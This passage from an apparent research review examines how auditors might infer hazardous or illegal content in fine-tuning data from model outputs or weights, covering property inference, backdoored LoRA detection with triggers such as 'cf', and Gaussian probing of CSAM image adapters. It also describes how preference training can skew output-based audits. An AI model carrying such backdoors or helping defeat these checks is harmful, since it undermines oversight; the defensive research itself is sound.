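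The column for the base models is needed to tell whether fine-tuning made an estimate accurate. Pythia's estimate for mental disorders was within two points of the truth after fine-tuning, but it was just as close before, because the base model happened to write about mental disorders roughly as often as the patients in ChatDoctor did. Asking the models directly for the figures produced a similar coincidence. Llama-1's answer for digestive disorders was within 0.2 points of the truth, but its answer for childbirth was off by more than 9.

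Base models differ a lot in what they write about by default, so an investigator can't substitute one for another. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave several families of models minimal prompts with no topic. The GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%, while the Llama models wrote most often about literature, at 9.1%.

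Even with the right base model, the change in output doesn't always match the share of the training data that caused it. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) exaggerated the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' predictions at every token, so that the generated text showed mainly what fine-tuning had added. Another AI model had written the training documents and had put the same fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, in many of them. In four of the five fine-tuning sets, she appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents, and in the generated texts at between 0.31 and 1.02 times that rate. In the fifth set, she appeared in 0.5% of the documents but 49% of the generated texts, so an investigator who estimated the first figure from the second would have been too high by a factor of about 100. Exaggerating the differences may have contributed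 to this error, and ordinary sampling might have come closer.

### Why the method undercounted childbirth

The generation-based attack did worst on the childbirth property, whose true share was 10.6%. Even after full-text training, the errors correspond to estimates of only about 3.6% to 6.0%. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3 wrote about childbirth in just 0.28% of its medical texts, and the errors for the other two base models correspond to about 0.7% each. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training is the cause, since developers may have trained the models to avoid culturally sensitive topics such as pregnancy and abortion.

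That explanation fits Llama-3 better than the other two. Llama-1 and Pythia could not follow instructions until the researchers trained them to, so they had probably received little safety training, yet they avoided writing about childbirth almost as much as Llama-3 did. Llama-3, the only one of the three released as an assistant, came closest to the true figure after full-text training.

A low starting share doesn't fully explain the result either. Pythia started almost 10 points off on both digestive disorders and childbirth, but full-text training reduced the error to 1.8 points for digestive disorders and only to 6.2 for childbirth. The prompts may have played a part, since someone who is pregnant might be more likely to mention it immediately than to begin with "I have a medical question." Nobody has separated these causes. The method missed between two fifths and two thirds of a topic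 that appeared in one record in ten, and an investigator who didn't know the true share could not have noticed.

### What this implies for hazardous text

None of these experiments used hazardous text, so we can only infer how their results apply to it. The first concern is that refusals could distort the estimate. Suppose 5% of a model's training records contain hazardous protocols. Without refusals, the model would write about them in 5% of its outputs, but it refuses four times out of five. The investigator would then estimate about 1%, whether they dropped the refusals as unclear or counted them as harmless. Counting every refusal as hazardous would be no better, because models also refuse harmless requests. To correct the estimate, the investigator would need to know how often the model refuses when it would otherwise have written something hazardous, which its output doesn't show.

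A rare topic could also be missing from the model's output even if the model never refuses. G. and Lindsey gave a Llama model open-ended prompts such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting," and sampled 50 replies to each. For all eight prompts, the version trained as an assistant concentrated on fewer topics than the base version. If the same happens with the subject matter of a fine-tuning set, a topic found in 1% of the records might not appear in the replies at all.

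The sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most likely words, has a similar effect. When Huang and colleagues halved it from the default of 1, their estimate for models trained on 30% women fell from 35.5% to 20%, and their estimate for models trained on 70% women rose from 69.6% to 86.9%. Lowering the temperature made the minority look smaller in both cases. Hazardous records will nearly always be the minority, so a low temperature would probably hide them. Someone who has the weights can set the temperature, but an outsider using an interface may not know what it is.

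The errors are also large compared with the proportions that matter. An error of one or two points is tolerable when estimating whether 30% or 50% of a hospital's patients are women, but it is too large to distinguish a fine-tuning set that is 1% hazardous from one with no hazardous data. The closest test is in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, a June 2026 follow-up by the same team. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on sets of medical calculations in which 3%, 5% or 7% of the records used a particular equation for kidney function. After full-text training, the generation-based attack's estimates of that proportion were off by 1.04 points on average, while always answering 5% would have been off by 1.3.

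Errors could be smaller for text that the base model never writes, because even a few examples from the fine-tuned model would stand out when the two are compared. The labeller could still produce more false positives than true positives, as can happen when a grader labels the training records themselves.

The follow-up also found a large error in the other direction. After answers-only training, the generation-based attack missed the share of kidney equations by 20.8 points on average. The true shares were all 7% or less, so the attack must have greatly overestimated them, typically at around a quarter. The prompts may be partly responsible. The model had tended to calculate body mass index whatever the researchers asked for, so they added an instruction not to, and it may have used the kidney equation instead. An investigator counting hazardous texts could get a false alarm in the same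 way if a prompt steers the model away from its usual harmless topics.

Finally, the investigation itself may be dangerous. If the generation-based attack works on a model whose training data was 5% hazardous, 6,000 texts will include about 300 hazardous ones, which someone must label and store securely. Generating child sexual abuse images is a crime. The investigator could make generating text less dangerous by stopping each sample after a sentence or two, but that would often reveal the topic without showing whether the full text would have helped anyone cause harm. The word-frequency attack is more dangerous because it requires hazardous shadow models. Copying Huang and colleagues' design would mean training about 35 shadow models, some on data that is 80% hazardous.

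### When later training changes the output

The follow-up's main experiment tested whether further training after fine-tuning could change what an investigator infers. It used two common forms of preference training, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that score better by some standard. Developers normally use preference training to make answers more helpful or safer. Here the aim was to bring the share of women in the model's output closer to 50% without changing the fine-tuning set.

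Preference training worked against the generation-based attack. On Llama-1 models with full-text training, it raised the attack's average error from 3.5 points to 17.4 with one form of preference training and 13.6 with the other. Always answering 50% would have given an average error of about 13 points. The quality of the models' medical answers hardly changed, with similarity to real doctors' answers at 0.841 before and 0.842 and 0.841 after. An outsider would therefore see no suspicious drop in performance.

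Changing the prompts recovered some of the lost accuracy. With the more effective form of preference training, slightly reworded prompts still gave errors of 13 to 17 points. Prompts that set a scene, such as a patient walking into a clinic and describing symptoms, gave errors of 8 to 9 points. It would be sensible to try several kinds of prompt and treat large disagreements between their results as a warning sign.

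The word-frequency attack lost less accuracy. Its error on the same models rose from 3.3 points to 6.9 and 8.2, still well below the error from guessing. The preference training had changed how often the models wrote about women, but not the frequency of every word associated with them. On the new prompts, the frequency of "female" stopped tracking the true share of women, while the frequency of "her" tracked it almost as closely as before. *QuanText* (Wang, Lin and Fanti, 2026) describes the same difficulty for people trying to protect a dataset. Removing every record that mentions diabetes may not hide how common diabetes was, because the ages of the remaining patients can still reveal it. On the kidney equation, however, the word-frequency errors rose to between 1.3 and 1.4 points after full-text training, no better than guessing.

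In some cases preference training made the estimates more accurate. The error on the kidney equation fell from 20.8 points to 4.7 with one form of preference training and 2.0 with the other. It fell only because the team had steered the output towards 5% and the true proportions were all close to 5%. An output-based estimate is therefore weak support for a developer's own claim about its data. A developer who declared a hazardous proportion of 2% could train the model until its output gave the same figure, whatever the fine-tuning set contained.

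The same thing could happen without any intent to deceive. Ordinary safety training aims to stop a model from producing hazardous text, so it should push an output-based estimate towards zero even if a large share of the fine-tuning set was hazardous. If the developer did any safety training after fine-tuning, a low count of hazardous outputs is very little evidence about what the model learned from.

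## Reading the training objective from language-model weights

When a developer releases a model's weights or an adapter, an investigator can study how the weights differ from the base model's instead of studying what the model writes. The investigator gathers many models of known origin, subtracts the base model's weights from each, and reduces each difference to a list of features. They then train a meta-classifier to predict a model's origin from its features and apply it to the released model. The released model doesn't have to generate any text, so refusals can't distort the result and nobody has to store hazardous outputs.

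So far, researchers have mostly used this procedure to find out what a developer trained an adapter to do, which is a different question from what share of the training records were hazardous.

### Why raw weights are hard to compare

Suppose a small network has two hidden neurons. The first has incoming weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 2. The second has incoming weights of 0.3 and 0.5 and an outgoing weight of −1. If the two neurons swap places and keep their weights, the network computes the same function, but a program that reads the weights in order now starts with 0.3 instead of 0.9. This is called permutation symmetry. A layer of ten neurons has about 3.6 million equivalent orders, and training from a random start is equally likely to arrive at any of them.

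Ganju and colleagues' sorting method orders the neurons in each layer by the sum of their weights, according to the survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021). In the example, the incoming weights add up to 1.0 and 0.8, so the same neuron comes first whatever order the network lists them in. Ganju and colleagues' set-based method uses a design for unordered collections from *Deep Sets*, by Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues. A small function turns each neuron's weights into a few numbers, and the meta-classifier adds these up across the layer, so the order of the neurons doesn't affect the total.

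Ganju and colleagues could use these methods to tell from a smile detector's weights how attractive the people in its training photographs were. They could also tell from the weights of a Bitcoin-mining detector whether its training logs came from machines patched against two well-known processor flaws.

Fine-tuned models largely avoid the ordering problem because they start from the same base. The best evidence comes from research on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a secret trigger. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers to recognise backdoored models from their weights. Sorting the weights raised the AUROC from 0.44 to 0.90 for one type of image network trained from random starts, but lowered it from 0.98 to 0.81 when the same type was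 fine-tuned from a shared base. The researchers suggest that each neuron in the fine-tuned networks already has a role set by the shared base, so sorting discards useful information. Subtracting the base model's weights raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.97 on language models that answer questions.

Adapters have an ambiguity of their own, because only the product of the matrices B and A affects the model. Doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A leaves the product unchanged. More generally, for any invertible r × r matrix G,

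(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

so infinitely many different files describe the same adapter. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, avoid this by describing the product, using singular value decomposition.

### Magnitude, shape and direction

Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input direction v, produces one output direction u, and has a strength σ, called a singular value. The largest comes first. Take a weight difference with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). It turns the input (1, 1) into (4, 4), which is four times as long, and the input (1, −1) into (2, −2), which is twice as long. The singular values are therefore 4 and 2. (In this example the input and output directions are the same, but they usually differ.)

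Three variations on this matrix show what the features measure:

| Rows of the weight difference | Singular values | Frobenius norm | Stable rank | Strongest direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), (1, 3) | 4, 2 | 4.47 | 1.25 | (1, 1) |
| (6, 2), (2, 6) | 8, 4 | 8.94 | 1.25 | (1, 1) |
| (2.24, 2.24), (2.24, 2.24) | 4.47, 0 | 4.47 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| (3, −1), (−1, 3) | 4, 2 | 4.47 | 1.25 | (1, −1) |

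The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, measures magnitude, or how far the weights moved. It doubles in the second row. The stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value, measures shape, or how evenly the change is spread over different directions. It falls to 1 in the third row because all of the change lies along one direction. The last row has the same magnitude and shape as the first, but its strongest change is in a different direction, so a classifier that used only magnitude and shape could not distinguish the two matrices.

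The calculation is fast even for large models. An adapter of rank 8 has at most eight nonzero singular values per matrix, and Han and colleagues compute them from a small 8 × 8 matrix without building the full product. This took 0.78 milliseconds, compared with 73 milliseconds for the direct method, which is fast enough for a hosting site to run it on every upload.

### Telling apart adapters with different objectives

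In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) tested all three kinds of feature on 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. The adapters changed the query and value matrices, which help the model combine information from different tokens, in all 28 layers. The training data came from a public Anthropic collection of paired answers, in which people had marked the more helpful or more harmless answer of each pair.

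| Group | Adapters | How Paul made them |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers |
| Inverted harmlessness | 8 | Preference training towards the more harmful answer |
| Inverted helpfulness | 6 | Preference training towards the less helpful answer |
| Refusal steering | 6 | Direct edits meant to weaken refusals, with no training |
| Sycophancy steering | 4 | Direct edits meant to make the model agree with users, with no training |
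| Earlier pilot | 4 | Preference training; not part of the main analyses |

The preference training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of one answer in a pair relative to the other. Both DPO groups had the same settings and 200 training examples, and ran for 50 to 2,000 steps.

Paul trained a classifier on about 70% of the adapters and tested it on the rest. The classifier separated healthy adapters from altered ones with an AUROC of 1.00, and it did equally well on all six pairings of the first four groups. On average, it gave direction features ten times as much weight as shape features and thirty times as much as magnitude features. Magnitude mainly tracked the number of training steps, whatever the objective.

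These scores are weaker evidence than they appear. Only one of the six pairings, inverted harmlessness against inverted helpfulness, compares adapters made by the same method. In the other five, the classifier could have succeeded by recognising the method. The test set for the same-method pairing contained only five adapters. If three came from one group and two from the other, a classifier that scored them at random would separate them perfectly one time in ten. The AUROC for this pairing was 0.83 using the value matrices alone, with a confidence interval from 0.25 to 1.00, and 0.50 using the query matrices alone.

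A second analysis gives better evidence. Without using the labels, Paul looked for the single direction along which the DPO adapters' weights varied most. That direction separated the two objectives perfectly and had almost no correlation with the number of steps. Even with only 14 adapters, random positions would produce such a clean split less than once in a thousand tries. But the adapters shared a random seed, so those within a group probably trained on the same 200 examples and differed mainly in how long they trained. The split may therefore reflect which 200 examples each group trained on rather than what those examples had in common. Testing this would require training every adapter on a fresh sample.

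### Does the score predict harmful behaviour?

Paul also gave the models 330 harmful requests and used a safety classifier to judge their replies. The inverted-harmlessness adapters complied with 26.6% of the requests on average, and the healthy ones with 11.2%. Compliance rose with training and levelled off between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The inverted-helpfulness adapters complied with 15.3%, short of the ten-point increase Paul had set in advance as the threshold for a real effect.

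Across 24 adapters, the rank correlation between the weight classifier's score and harmful compliance was 0.72. Nearly all of this correlation comes from the gap between two clusters. Healthy adapters scored around 0.001, while DPO adapters scored around 0.999, including the inverted-helpfulness adapters that were hardly more compliant than the healthy ones. Most of the 24 were also in the classifier's training set. A high score therefore meant that an adapter resembled Paul's DPO adapters, some of which were not noticeably dangerous.

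Within the inverted-harmlessness group, the size of the weight difference had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with compliance. This could help an investigator who already knew the objective estimate how severe the effect was. The investigator could not use it to infer what proportion of the training data was hazardous, because Paul varied how long the adapters trained and never mixed harmful preferences with harmless ones.

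### When someone makes the adapter another way

The classifier failed completely on the steering adapters, which Paul made by measuring how the model's internal activity differed between contrasting inputs and writing that difference directly into the adapter's matrices. The classifier was trained on healthy and DPO adapters, and it gave every steering adapter a lower score than every DPO adapter, for an AUROC of 0.00. Random scoring would give about 0.50, so the classifier had detected a real difference but scored it in the wrong direction.

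Paul's explanation is that DPO builds up a change over many small steps and in many directions, while steering adds a single direction all at once. But the steering adapters were also broken, making the model repeat tokens endlessly at every strength tested. The safety classifier labeled 99.4% of this output unsafe, but GPT-4o found nothing harmful in 300 samples. Nobody knows whether the weight-based classifier would have done better on working adapters made by an unfamiliar method. Paul recommends a separate classifier for each known method, plus a general check for anything unusual.

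Huster and colleagues saw a milder version of the same problem. Their detector scored between 0.89 and 1.00 in five rounds of a backdoor-detection competition, but only 0.52 in a round where the organisers used different kinds of models and triggers for training and testing. On small image classifiers, however, a detector trained on one kind of trigger still scored 0.83 to 1.00 on another, provided the researchers sorted the weights.

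An outsider examining an anonymous adapter can't be sure that their collection of known models includes any made the same way, so a clean result from a classifier like Paul's would be very weak evidence.

### Detecting backdoored adapters

A backdoor detector has produced the strongest test results so far. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) built one for each of three small language models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B). They reduced each adapter to 20 numbers by calculating five features from each of four attention matrices in one layer. The features measured the magnitude and shape of the adapter's change to the weights, including how much of the change lay in the strongest direction and how extreme the individual entries were.

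For each model, they used 400 harmless adapters and 100 backdoored ones to train the detector and set its threshold, then tested it on 50 of each. The harmless adapters were trained on ordinary tasks such as coding and answering questions. The backdoored adapters had learned to give an attacker's chosen output after seeing the rare token "cf" or the words "Important update:". Only 1%, 3% or 5% of their training examples contained the backdoor. The detectors made no mistakes on any of the three models.

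This method can detect poisoned examples that make up only 1% of an otherwise ordinary fine-tuning set, but it may work less well as a test for hazardous data. A backdoor is unusually easy to see in the weights because every poisoned example trains the model on the same simple rule, which concentrates the change in a few directions. A hundred hazardous protocols on different subjects have no single rule in common, and their effect on the weights may look much like that of a hundred harmless protocols.

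The test conditions also favored the detector. The harmless test adapters came from four of the eight datasets that supplied the harmless training adapters, so the test didn't measure how often the detector would flag a harmless adapter for an unfamiliar task. Even for familiar tasks, no false alarms in 50 adapters is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. The researchers assumed that the attacker didn't know about the detector and wouldn't try to spread the weight change over more directions.

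Each model needed its own detector because the differences between models were larger than the differences between clean and backdoored adapters. A new model therefore requires a new labelled collection of adapters.

### Recognising tasks and single examples

In *W2T*, Han and colleagues aim for a more general method. They feed an adapter's singular values and directions into a neural network, which learns to predict facts about the adapter. They trained the network separately on several large collections of adapters.

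The collection closest to hazardous text has 20,000 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, each trained on one short text that people had labelled using 28 categories of emotion. W2T predicted these labels from the weights alone with an AUROC of 0.61, while other methods scored between 0.48 and 0.52. W2T did much better on image adapters trained on pictures of one person's face, scoring 0.90.

Text content is evidently harder to recover than facial features, although the comparison isn't quite fair because each face adapter was trained on 21 images. More importantly, each text adapter was trained on a single record, so an emotion was present in either all of the training set or none of it. If the signal is this weak when the proportion is 0% or 100%, an emotion that appears in only a few per cent of a mixed set could be very hard to detect. More records might strengthen the signal, but Han and colleagues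 didn't test that.

Predicting performance was far easier. On 10,000 adapters trained for a science quiz under varied settings, W2T predicted each one's accuracy to within 0.32 percentage points on average. It was also fairly good at finding adapters trained for the same task. When it compared a new adapter with a pool covering four tasks, the closest match was for the right task 71% of the time if the new adapter had trained on 256 examples, and 38% if it had trained on one. Guessing among four tasks of similar size would be right about a quarter of the time.

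A hosting site could use a tool like this to sort unlabelled uploads by task and first review those closest to known biology or hacking adapters. But it would flag a harmless virology tutor as well as a dangerous one.

### Reading directions without labelled models

All of these classifiers depend on a collection of models with known origins. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, avoid this requirement by examining the directions themselves. They take the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer and record how closely the model's internal activity aligns with each direction during ordinary conversations. They then flag any input that pushes the activity outside the range recorded, on the theory that it has triggered something the model learned in fine-tuning.

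For eight of nine kinds of backdoored model, this method flagged 93% to 100% of the conversations that contained the trigger and wrongly flagged less than 1% of ordinary ones. For the ninth, it flagged 67% of the conversations that contained the trigger. The paper attributes this lower rate to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also came up often in the ordinary conversations.

They also tested models that other researchers had trained to forget something. The method flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, but only 36% of questions about dangerous biology and computer security in Zephyr-RMU. They restored 77% of Zephyr-RMU's original performance on WMDP-Bio, the set of questions about dangerous biology, by changing the activity along the directions they had found. Investigating a model this way might therefore bring back a capability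 its developer had tried to remove. As with circuit breaking, a strong hazardous direction can also result from a safety measure.

The method avoids hazardous shadow models, but the investigator has to run the model, and the method can reveal only behaviours that the conversations trigger. If none of the conversations touches on nerve agents, the investigator will miss a direction related to them.

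### From an objective to a proportion

Zhong and Raghunathan also checked how well these directions reflect the make-up of a real fine-tuning set. They ran a million conversations through OLMo 7B, an open model with public training data, and had an AI model describe what set off each of roughly 1,000 directions. They then had another AI model label 3,000 sampled training examples by subject. Each range below covers the two stages of OLMo's fine-tuning:

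| Subject | Share of training examples | Directions found |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.84–7.74% | 15 |
| Politics | 1.74–3.74% | 0 |
| Poetry | 0.97–1.27% | 3 |
| Prompts for the image generator Midjourney | 0.10–0.13% | 3 |
| Emoji | 0.07–0.13% | 1 |

Mathematics produced two or three directions for each percentage point of the data, Midjourney prompts produced more than twenty, and politics produced none. The smallest shares are imprecise, since 0.1% of 3,000 examples is only three, but no plausible correction would make the number of directions proportional to the amount of data. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on a subject doesn't always change a model's behaviour. OLMo could solve only 8.5% of a set of school mathematics problems despite all its training on the subject. If the base model already writes about politics much as the training examples do, fine-tuning changes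 little and leaves little trace. By the same reasoning, hazardous text might leave a strong trace in a model that had never seen anything like it and a faint one in a model that already knew the material.

One result shows a feature of the weights changing with the proportion of poisoned training examples. In their Llama adapters, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues translated the strongest direction of one matrix into words and looked for the backdoor's output, "HACKED", among the top 20. They counted the word as position 21 if it was absent. Its average position was 20.4 when 1% of the training examples were poisoned, 9.6 at 3% and 4.8 at 5%. An investigator could in principle use this relationship to estimate the proportion, but they would have to know which word to look for, and at 1% it was usually missing from the top 20.

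The obvious next step is to train the meta-classifier to predict proportions instead of objectives. Berthold (2025), in *Property Inference Attacks with Fully-Connected Neural Networks*, extended the method of Ganju and colleagues in this way, dividing the possible proportions into as many as 20 bands, and found that narrower bands gave less accurate answers. Those networks were small and trained on tables of data. None of the studies in this group has varied the share of hazardous text in a language model's training data while keeping the subject, the training method and the length of training the same.

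Such an experiment would be expensive. Huster and colleagues found that their classifiers generally needed about 50 training models to work well. If each of five proportions of hazardous data, including zero, needed that many, the investigator would have to train 250 adapters for every combination of base model and training method, 200 of them on data that included hazardous records. Paul withheld the weights of a much smaller collection of adapters because the altered ones gave more harmful answers, and published only the collection's features and test scores.

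## Screening image adapters for child sexual abuse material

The tests that come closest to detecting illegal training data directly have been on image generators. In April 2026, researchers from MIT, Boston University and the child-safety nonprofit Thorn tested a detector on real adapters that people had made to generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published a second method. The institute used only harmless adapters, but measured more closely what can be inferred from the weights about the mix of training images. Neither team had to generate any abuse images.

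### Why investigators can't test the output

Testers can check for most hazardous data by generating samples and counting the hazardous ones, but for CSAM the test would itself be a crime in many countries. Zewe, in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, reports that generating such images is illegal in the US regardless of intent. American courts have disagreed about possession, but that doesn't help a tester, because an output test also produces images. Lee (2026), in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, reports that a district court dismissed a charge of possessing AI-generated abuse images at home but let the charges of producing and distributing them stand, and that the government appealed only the possession ruling. Companies and researchers who want to run such tests have no federal protections, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress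 Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*.

British companies have had the same problem. Hanson (2025) wrote as a Home Office minister in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the law either blocked companies from testing whether a model could produce CSAM or exposed them to significant legal risk. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers authorise testers, and the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

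The same Act creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. That section was not in force when the Act received Royal Assent. Once it is in force, an investigator who downloads a suspect adapter could commit an offence by having the file, although there is a defence for people preventing, detecting or investigating crime. A hosting site also has a defence if it didn't know what it was storing and removes the file promptly once it finds out. It isn't clear whether a flag from a classifier would count as knowledge.

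The offence depends on what someone made the adapter for, which may differ from what they trained it on. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet says offenders train models on large amounts of abuse imagery or on the likeness of a specific child. In the second case, the fine-tuning set could be ordinary family photographs.

### Gaussian probing

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it in a series of steps, guided by the user's prompt, until a picture is left. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, use the noise but leave out the prompt and the picture. Their method, Gaussian probing, has five steps:

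1. Load the adapter into its base model.
2. Draw a batch of random starting points from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, as the model would when making a picture.
3. Feed each one to the model without a prompt, and record the activity in chosen inner layers at 30 points in the noise-removal process.
4. Average the recordings, which gives a list of numbers describing how the adapted model behaves.
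5. Train a simple linear classifier on the lists from adapters of known kinds, then apply it to the unknown adapter.

Suriyakumar told Zewe that the team never runs the model all the way to the end, so no image ever exists.

The resulting features describe what the adapter does to the model, so different files that describe the same adapter get the same features.

Better probes may exist, and other researchers look for them by adjusting random inputs until they separate the classes as well as possible. Suriyakumar and colleagues chose not to do this because the adjusted inputs might lead a model to generate CSAM, and searching for them might legally count as intent. They also ruled out an earlier image-free method because it requires a few example images of what the investigator is looking for.

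### Content or dataset identity

The team first tried the method on adult pornography, which is legal to study. They trained adapters for three image generators (Stable Diffusion 1.5, the larger SDXL, and FLUX.1-dev) on several harmless and several pornographic image collections. They randomized each adapter's rank, learning rate, number of steps and number of images so that a classifier couldn't use these settings to tell the two kinds of adapter apart. For comparison, they trained a second classifier on a compressed version of the adapters' raw weights.

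Both classifiers were almost perfect under ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back some of the adapters for testing. But adapters trained on the same image collection then appear in both the training and test sets, so a classifier can do well by recognising the collection. The researchers therefore ran a harder test, leaving one harmless and one pornographic collection out of the classifiers' training data. In this test, the classifier using raw weights did better than the one using Gaussian probing on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, but worse on SDXL.

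A further experiment tested whether each set of features reflected the content of the training images or the identity of the dataset. Features that reflect content should separate adapters trained on a harmless collection from those trained on a pornographic one, but should not separate adapters trained on two different harmless collections. Gaussian probing showed this pattern on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, with a high AUROC between classes and an AUROC near 0.5 within each class. Raw weights separated collections even when they belonged to the same class. On SDXL, Gaussian probing seemed to reflect a mixture of content and dataset identity.

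Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that Gaussian probing is the safer choice even where it scored lower. Their argument isn't decisive, because a classifier may not use information that identifies a collection even when its features contain it, and raw weights scored higher on unseen collections for two of the three models.

Adapters from the hosting site Civitai gave better evidence. The team downloaded more than 1,000 SDXL adapters, about half of them pornographic. (The paper gives a total of 1,118, but its two groups add up to 1,018.) Gaussian probing and the raw-weight classifier both had an AUROC of about 0.92 at first. But people who made pornographic adapters tended to use higher ranks (a median of 64 against 32) and higher learning rates, which suggests that their adapters changed the weights more. A classifier given only the size of the change in each layer did about as well as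 the raw-weight classifier. When the researchers evened out those sizes in the test adapters, the AUROC for raw weights fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while Gaussian probing rose from 0.924 to 0.943.

Hidden differences of this kind also inflated the early results on census records. They could easily mislead an investigator checking whether a model was trained on hazardous text, if the people who train on such text prefer certain settings or tools.

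### The test on real harmful adapters

For the main test, Suriyakumar and colleagues worked through authorised organisations, which kept the CSAM adapters throughout. The researchers trained classifiers to sort adapters as harmless, adult pornography or CSAM. The harmless and adult pornography classes came from about 1,000 Civitai adapters.

| Image generator | CSAM adapters | Share detected by Gaussian probing | Harmless adapters wrongly classed as CSAM |
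|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 100% | Under 1% |
| SDXL | 34 | 100% | Under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 100% | 4.21% |

Raw weights were much worse for separating CSAM adapters from the others, with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.87. They provide very many features, and there were few CSAM adapters to learn from.

The paper is inconsistent about how often the method classed adult adapters as CSAM. Its text gives a rate of 1.90% for FLUX.1-dev, which it says had the highest error rates, but a figure caption gives 2–4%. Some of these may not be errors, since an adapter that its maker labelled as adult pornography could have been trained on abuse images. Someone with legal authority would have to check. Zewe describes the result as 100 percent accuracy, which is right for the CSAM adapters but leaves out the false alarms. On a site that receives thousands of uploads a month, even a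 1% false alarm rate would mean flagging dozens of harmless adapters.

The perfect detection rate should also be read with some caution, because finding 18 out of 18 is compatible with a true rate some way below 100%. A more serious problem is that the team reported no equivalent of the leave-one-dataset-out test for CSAM. They reasonably withheld where the adapters came from and how they were verified, because these details could help people find the adapters. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether many of the 126 shared a maker or a training tool. If they did, the classifier might partly have learned to recognise the maker or tool. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the results as evidence that the classes are separable in this data, and don't claim near-perfect detection in practice.

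FLUX.1-dev had the most false alarms on harmless adapters. Security and computing constraints also limited the team to four random starting points per adapter on this model, compared with 512 on the other two. More starting points might reduce the false alarms, but FLUX.1-dev also has a different design, so the comparison can't show the cause.

It is also unclear how much one can infer about the training data from a positive result. Image generators can combine things they learned separately, so a model trained on adult pornography and harmless pictures of children may be able to produce CSAM without having trained on any. The detector looks for adapters specialised to produce CSAM, and some of those could have been fine-tuned without any illegal images. This hardly matters to a hosting site deciding whether to remove a file, but a regulator who wanted to show that a developer had *held*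 abuse images would need other evidence.

### Reading the subject from one direction

Gaussian probing still requires running a dangerous model. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) avoid running the model in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*. They compute the singular value decomposition of each weight difference and keep only the leading left singular vector, u₁, which is the output direction of the strongest component.

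To see why u₁ should carry the subject, suppose an adapter has learned exactly one thing. It needs a cue that tells it when to act, and a direction to add to the model's internal activity when the cue appears. If a is the cue, w the added direction and γ the strength, then

ΔW = γwaᵀ, and for any input x, ΔWx = γ(aᵀx)w

Let w be (0.6, 0.8), a be (1, 0) and γ be 2. The input (5, 7) contains five units of the cue, so the adapter adds 2 × 5 × (0.6, 0.8), or (6, 8). The input (0, 7) contains none, so the adapter adds nothing. Anything the adapter adds lies along (0.6, 0.8), the direction u₁. Choosing a different trigger word changes a, and choosing a greater strength changes γ, but w has to stay roughly the same for the adapter to keep producing its subject.

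The way LoRA training starts is another reason to prefer the left vector. B begins at zero and A at random values, so the first training step changes only B. If the training data pushes the full matrix in the direction waᵀ, then after one step with learning rate η the adapter is

B₁A₀ = −ηw(A₀ᵀA₀a)ᵀ

The direction w is unchanged, but the random matrix A₀ distorts the cue. Two people who train adapters on the same subject should therefore get similar left vectors but less similar right vectors, at least early in training.

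Real adapters learn more than one thing, so u₁ only approximates w. Africa and colleagues prove a limit on the error. For example, if everything else in ΔW is at most a fifth as strong as the main part, u₁ is within about 15 degrees of w.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, they took u₁ from 16 matrices in the layers where the prompt influences the picture, and joined the results into a list of 12,480 numbers. They then trained 957 harmless adapters, each on a single subject: 300 each used faces from one age group, 300 each used one genus of living thing, and the other 357 covered birds, scenes, objects, textures and types of land cover. A simple classifier sorted the adapters into these seven categories with an average AUROC of 0.976. When limited to one category per adapter, it was right 76% of the time, averaged over the categories, compared with 14% for guessing.

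The same classifiers could not recover the rank, learning rate or optimiser from u₁, with AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.55. That is reassuring after the trouble with raw weights on Civitai. The team also compared u₁ with other features of the same matrices:

| Feature | AUROC, seven categories |
|---|---|
| Three strongest output directions | 0.985 |
| Strongest output direction (u₁) | 0.979 |
| Eight largest singular values | 0.959 |
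| Size of the change in each layer | 0.850 |
| Strongest input direction (v₁) | 0.822 |

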